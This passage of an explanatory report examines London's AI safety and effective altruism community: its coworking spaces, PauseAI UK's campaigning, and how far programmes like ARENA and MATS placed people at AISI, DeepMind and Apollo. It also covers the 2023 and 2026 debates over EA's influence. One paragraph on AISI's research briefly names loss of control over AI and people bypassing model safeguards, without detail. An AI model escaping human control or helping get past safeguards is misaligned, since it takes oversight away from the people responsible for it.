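A smaller shared office near Farringdon, the Impact First Coworking Space, has closer ties to EA. Arcadia Impact, the charity that runs it, supports EA groups at Imperial, UCL, King's and the London School of Economics. The charity was called the London EA Hub for more than a year, and the office was named LEAH after it. People there work on global health and animal welfare as well as AI. In September 2025, when the office was still called LEAH, the London Effective Giving Community, whose members donate part of their income, invited people to spend a Sunday working there.

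*LEAH Coworking Space*, a funding appeal by Arcadia Impact, reports that running the space cost £140,090 in a year, excluding salaries. Rent made up 76% of this and food 21%. The total came to £467 per desk per month and about £25 per recorded visit, which implies about 25 desks and 5,600 visits, or about 22 people each working day.

AI safety grew within Arcadia, an EA organisation, whose grant descriptions went from not mentioning AI to featuring it prominently in two years. Good Ventures' *London Effective Altruism Hub* lists a November 2022 grant of $445,000 for EA student groups and an office for EA projects. A year later, Open Philanthropy gave £318,410 for the office and for "effective altruism and AI safety groups" at the same universities. The description of the October 2024 grant of £1,256,600, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Arcadia Impact*, also names two AI safety projects. One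 is the research programme LASR Labs, and the other is Safe AI London, which works with students and is separate from LISA despite the similar legal name. The descriptions don't show how Arcadia divided the money.

### Campaigning for a halt

PauseAI UK wants a worldwide pause in AI development until an international agency can decide when more powerful systems are safe to build. Its events train campaigners and put pressure on politicians. In June 2025 about 60 volunteers from around the world came to London for its first conference, PauseCon, to learn how to organise and speak in public. That September it held a party for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October it held a screening in Parliament of a documentary about Californian AI legislation, and in December it helped organise a debate among MPs.

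In February 2026, PauseAI UK and other groups led about 300 people past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross, the district LISA is moving to. PauseAI UK called it the largest protest yet to focus exclusively on AI's risks. Pull the Plug, a group more concerned with harms that AI already causes, brought as many marchers as PauseAI. PauseAI therefore brought at most about 150 people, roughly three times the turnout at its largest protest a year or so earlier.

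LISA counts a resident taking a safety job at an AI company as a success, whereas PauseAI UK wants the companies to stop building more powerful systems. The two groups still draw on some of the same people. PauseAI UK appealed for donations on the EA Forum in spring 2026. Its costs were about £100,000 a year, and its parent organisation had promised to cover them only until the end of June. PauseAI UK had raised around £5,000 by then and hoped to hold a protest at least twice as large within six months.

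### Ties to EA, and what was still running

| Gathering or place | Tie to EA | Latest dated activity |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | Open Philanthropy funding; hosts events for EA Global attendees | December 2026 |
| LEAH | An EA charity runs it, with Open Philanthropy funding | September 2025 |
| Women in AI Safety | Advertised on the EA Forum | February 2025 (probable) |
| Paperclip Club | Advertised on the EA Forum | Undated |
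| PauseAI UK | Sought donations on the EA Forum | Spring 2026 |
| London Alignment Workshop | An AI safety organisation runs it; LISA residents among speakers | March 2026 |
| AI Safety London | None known | Undated |
| King's reading group | None known | August 2025 |
| Newspeak House study group | None known; it studies the field from outside | 2025–26 course |

Only LISA is known to have been active in late 2026. The Westminster conference that November was a single event, and the Newspeak House study group belonged to a course that has probably ended. Some of the others may have continued, since small groups often arrange meetings by Telegram, WhatsApp or email and leave little public trace. But small groups also tend to depend on one or two volunteers, who may move away or lose interest, while LISA has paid staff and a lease.

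## Did this community supply staff to AISI, DeepMind and safety organisations?

People who want to work on AI safety in London can easily meet people who hire for it, and some get jobs in the field. How much credit the community deserves depends on which of three claims someone is making.

The weakest claim is that some staff have taken part in EA or attended its events. Their own statements or an attendance record would establish this, but a job at AISI or a friend in the movement would not. A stronger claim is that the community helped them get the job. For that, the person or the employer has to describe the help, as Bentham's Bulldog did in crediting a job to a contact made around EA Global. The strongest claim is that they would not have done such work without that help. This requires a comparison with similar people who did not get the help, because nobody can observe what one person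 would have done without it.

"The community" is ambiguous too. The training programmes closest to these employers are AI safety organisations, and many of their students may never have been to an EA event. The programmes overlap with EA mainly in who funds them and where they advertise.

### Training programmes

ARENA is a course at LISA that teaches the machine-learning skills needed for technical safety work. Its eighth round, in May and June 2026, drew 571 applications, up from about 370 in the previous round. Applicants took a coding test and then an interview. ARENA looked for technical ability. It also looked for people likely to go into AI safety, because the course would be just as useful to someone building more powerful AI. It selected 35 people, eight of whom could not come, and 26 finished.

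ARENA surveyed all 26 participants on the last day. Six had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, and six more were in hiring processes. In the January round, ARENA counted four of 29 participants in hiring processes and credited one of these to the course.

ARENA puts its students in contact with London employers. Google DeepMind researchers spoke at both 2026 rounds, as did people from AISI and Apollo Research, and students learn to use Inspect, AISI's software for testing models. Although the course teaches machine learning, it has ties to EA because it advertises on the 80,000 Hours job board and receives money from Coefficient Giving.

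MATS, which runs in Berkeley, London and remotely, is about as selective. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS used language models to screen and score them, let about 600 apply to individual mentors, and made about 120 offers. In one advert, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded organisations, including Apollo. In another, it specified that the 80% covers people who graduated before 2025, which gives everyone counted time to find a job but leaves out the most recent graduates.

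In spring 2024, 36 researchers extended their MATS projects in London, in Berkeley or remotely, and visited Google DeepMind's London offices. MATS interviewed and surveyed them about five months later and found that 61% were working full time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, so full-time work did not always mean an employer had hired them.

BlueDot Impact is much larger and less tied to the city. It grew out of Cambridge reading groups, moved to London in 2023 and shifted its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. More than 10,000 people have taken its free online courses. BlueDot Impact wrote on a jobs board that "hundreds" of its graduates worked at Anthropic, DeepMind and AISI, but didn't give a figure for each. The courses take 25 to 40 hours, so the total could include people who already worked at DeepMind when they took one.

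BlueDot Impact also advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but does not explain what counts as impactful. If that rate held for all 10,000 graduates, 2,500 would have found such roles. BlueDot estimates on the same page that only a few thousand people in the world are working to make AI go well. It would then have supplied a very large part of the field, unless it counts many jobs outside the field as impactful or the rate applies only to recent courses.

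None of the three programmes appears to publish how many of its graduates AISI, Google DeepMind or Apollo has hired.

### Careers with a public account

Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at AISI, and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he gives his reasons: technical safety research was moving too slowly, coordination between AI developers and society needed more resources, and governments had a large part to play. He mentions no EA group, event or introduction. One may have been involved, but the reasons he gives are enough to explain the move. Irving has since announced that he is leaving for California to start a research non-profit.

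Liza Tennant took ARENA's fifth course and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. ARENA mentions both facts when it lists Tennant as a guest speaker, but does not claim that the course led to the job. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, also works at Google DeepMind and still writes and teaches some of ARENA's material. People at DeepMind therefore help to train possible future colleagues, so it is hard to say which organisation supplies staff to the other.

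The best support for the boldest claim comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo and has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. He is better placed to judge this than anyone else, but he is still guessing about what he would have done otherwise. If he is right, this one case may matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, because Apollo went on to employ other people. However, he was crediting MATS, an AI safety programme, and not EA London.

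By contrast, when BlueDot's founders wanted to work on AI safety in 2021, they found no courses, no career paths and few people to talk to, so they started their own reading groups. They were in Cambridge, an hour from London, where EA London had been running events for at least eight years.

### What alumni credit

No public survey seems to have asked staff at AISI, Google DeepMind or Apollo how they entered the field. Effective Altruism UK planned to ask EA organisations about its part in their hiring, which would have directly tested the claim that it helped, but the charity does not appear to have published any answers.

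The nearest substitute is a survey that MATS sent to its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 123 respondents, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Respondents could apparently choose more than one answer. Skills were the most common single answer, so MATS's conclusion that connections and credentials mattered more holds only if the other three answers are added together.

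These answers are decent evidence that MATS helped some people get jobs. A reference from a well-known researcher is useful to an employer with hundreds of applications to read. But alumni who are doing well are more likely to reply, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The survey also can't show how many people each employer hired. In the newest cohort, 94% of respondents appear under AI safety organisations and 100% under leading AI companies, so 94% are counted in both categories.

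### How selection inflates the results

ARENA's summer figures show how much the answer depends on what is counted.

| Outcome on the last day | People | Share of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a job or was in a hiring process | 12 | 46% |
| Had a job | 6 | 23% |
| Was in a hiring process that came from being at ARENA or LISA | 2 | 8% |
| Had a job offer that came after the course began | 0 | 0% |

All six people with jobs had their offers before the course started. This is less surprising because eight of the 26 came from AI safety work or another fellowship. ARENA reported this openly, but the 46% figure alone gives a very different impression.

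Comparing graduates with everyone ARENA turned down would not solve the problem. Suppose that 40 of the 571 applicants would have got a job in AI safety that summer with or without the course, and that ARENA selected six of them through its coding test and interviews. Then six of the 26 graduates (23%) would have jobs in the field, compared with 34 of the other 545 applicants (about 6%). Graduates would be almost four times as likely to have such a job, even though the course had made no difference.

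A better comparison would use applicants who only just missed a place. ARENA could also use the people it accepted who could not come. There were eight in the summer and nine in the winter, which is too few to say much about, but several years of data might be enough. Anyone making the comparison would need to check why these people did not come, since someone who turned down the course because of a new job would not be a fair comparison. None of ARENA, MATS or BlueDot has published a comparison of any kind.

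The last day of a course is also early to look for results. The two hiring processes may have led to jobs, and a further 13 participants were applying or planned to. Participants estimated that it would have taken them almost ten weeks to learn alone what ARENA taught in five. One thought speed mattered less than the course having "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". A simple count of jobs can leave out the benefit of getting people into the field a few months sooner or keeping them from giving up.

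If ARENA helps someone get a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken, it changes that person's career but adds little to AI safety. One course had 571 people competing for places, so there is probably no shortage of capable beginners. Experienced people who can lead a team or start an organisation may be much harder to replace.

In *We should shut down EA UK, change our mind*, Nash declined to claim that EA UK had caused the movement's success in Britain. The evidence from the training programmes does not justify claiming more than Nash did.

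### Other routes into the same jobs

DeepMind started in London in 2010, before EA London held its first social. It was recruiting AI researchers when the local EA group was still a monthly gathering, and it would have needed staff even if the group had never existed. Some of the influence probably ran the other way, as people moved to London to work on AI and then discovered the group's meetups.

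AISI began in 2023 as the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. It has since recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from other organisations, and advertises its vacancies openly. On its *Careers* page, AISI invites researchers, engineers, policy analysts and operators "from a wide range of backgrounds". In an advert for its Model Transparency team, it asked for strong research in technical AI safety "or adjacent fields", and said it would also consider people with broader experience of advanced language models.

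Networks can still matter when recruitment is open. Someone who has done MATS or ARENA is more likely to have the research record the advert describes, and may already have met the team. Joseph Bloom, who leads Model Transparency, gave a careers talk to ARENA students in an earlier round. But an applicant from a university laboratory or an AI company could meet the same requirements without attending either programme.

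Universities supply many of the people who do go through the programmes. Twelve of ARENA's 26 summer graduates had doctorates or were working towards them, and the group's expertise included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Universities had spent years training these twelve as researchers before they joined ARENA, which may have shown them a way into AI safety.

AISI is also part of a government department, so it can draw on the civil service for policy and operations staff. But EA London has a network for civil servants, which makes it hard to separate recruitment through the civil service from recruitment through the EA community. Only the people who moved to AISI could say whether the network played a part.

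### The charge of undue influence

A small network can affect policy by supplying only a few staff, if they advise ministers. Journalists and campaigners raised this worry in autumn 2023, as Rishi Sunak's government prepared for its AI summit at Bletchley Park.

Byline Times (2023) reported that the taskforce included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly supported EA. Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he worked at OpenAI and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which the government chose as a partner for the summit. The department responsible did not respond when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

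*Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), a campaign report by The Citizens, raised a different connection: another of Sunak's advisers was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, which backs start-ups. Its investors included the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

The first report gives good grounds for asking about conflicts of interest and documents Christiano's support for EA. But the connections it describes ran through American funders and research organisations, and it gives no sign that a London group or conference led to the appointment. The second report concerns the AI industry's access to government, which existed with or without EA. Sunak's later work raises the same issue of industry access. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, concerns his paid post as senior adviser to Anthropic.

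One reply to the critics is that the government needed advice from people who understood advanced AI, and in 2023 many of those people worked at AI companies or had studied the risks with money from a few funders. Excluding them would have left officials with less expertise. This is a reasonable argument for hiring them, but not for leaving their interests undisclosed.

Irving's account shows how much influence a single adviser can have. Within days of joining AISI, he was helping to word the Seoul Commitments, an international set of promises by AI companies. He thinks such technical input improves policy. A critic could fairly answer that he had recently left one of those companies, which is a reason to watch the industry's influence at least as closely as EA's.

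A subtler version of the objection concerns which problems get attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that fear of a future superintelligence has shaped how funders spend their money. It cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research focused on alignment, and the Alignment Project, an AISI-backed international fund that offers researchers up to £1 million each.

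The Alignment Project accepts proposals from fields as different as computer science and cognitive science, so its grants need not go to a closed group. But its backers had already chosen the problem, and the critics object to that choice. AISI's wider work is more varied. Irving describes research on existing dangers, such as people bypassing a model's safeguards to get help with biological weapons, as well as on loss of control, a threat whose plausibility experts dispute. EA may well have helped to put loss of control on the agenda, but AISI has not worked on it to the exclusion of existing dangers.

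### The 2026 dispute and London

The argument became much louder in 2026. The Trump administration attacked EA for spreading "doom" about AI. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that critics called this a distraction from growing public concern. Others attacked the movement for being too friendly to the companies.

Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that EA's ties to AI companies had become too close, and that the movement was too willing to let AI take control of the future. The article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The journalist Alex Shultz argued in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026) that the flotation had made many Anthropic staff with EA sympathies extremely rich. Anthropic's chief executive,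 Dario Amodei, has a reputation as a key figure in the movement's early days but now denies any link, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

The first half of Williams's charge fits London's training programmes fairly well. Google DeepMind staff teach at ARENA, and MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some graduates go on to build more powerful systems. In an earlier MATS survey, two alumni said they worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. Two is a small number, but these cases show why ARENA tries to judge what applicants will do with their skills.

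The charge fits London less well in other respects. The city's programmes also work with AISI, and PauseAI UK, which wants to stop the companies, has raised money from the same community. No one has traced Anthropic's new wealth to London's EA groups. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes one well-documented move from an EA funder to the company, but that move has no evident connection with the city. The London programmes offer no evidence for the second half of the charge, about handing the future to AI.

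Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who came to EA through a book, had defended the movement a month earlier in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026). Olvera argued that AI safety is becoming a separate movement with its own ways of bringing people in, and that many join because they care about AI, not because of EA. Olvera added that people who think AI will probably kill everyone are a loud minority, and that most safety work deals with concrete problems such as cybersecurity and computer chips.

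Much of this is true of London. ARENA's January cohort included software engineers, doctoral students and a data scientist, and only one participant whose job was building the EA movement. The separation is less complete in funding, since Coefficient Giving supports both ARENA and LISA.

Some of the separation may also reflect a change in how people describe themselves. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. If that is happening in London, a survey that asked AISI or DeepMind staff whether they are effective altruists would miss some people the movement influenced. Asking which events they attended and who helped them find their jobs would avoid this problem.
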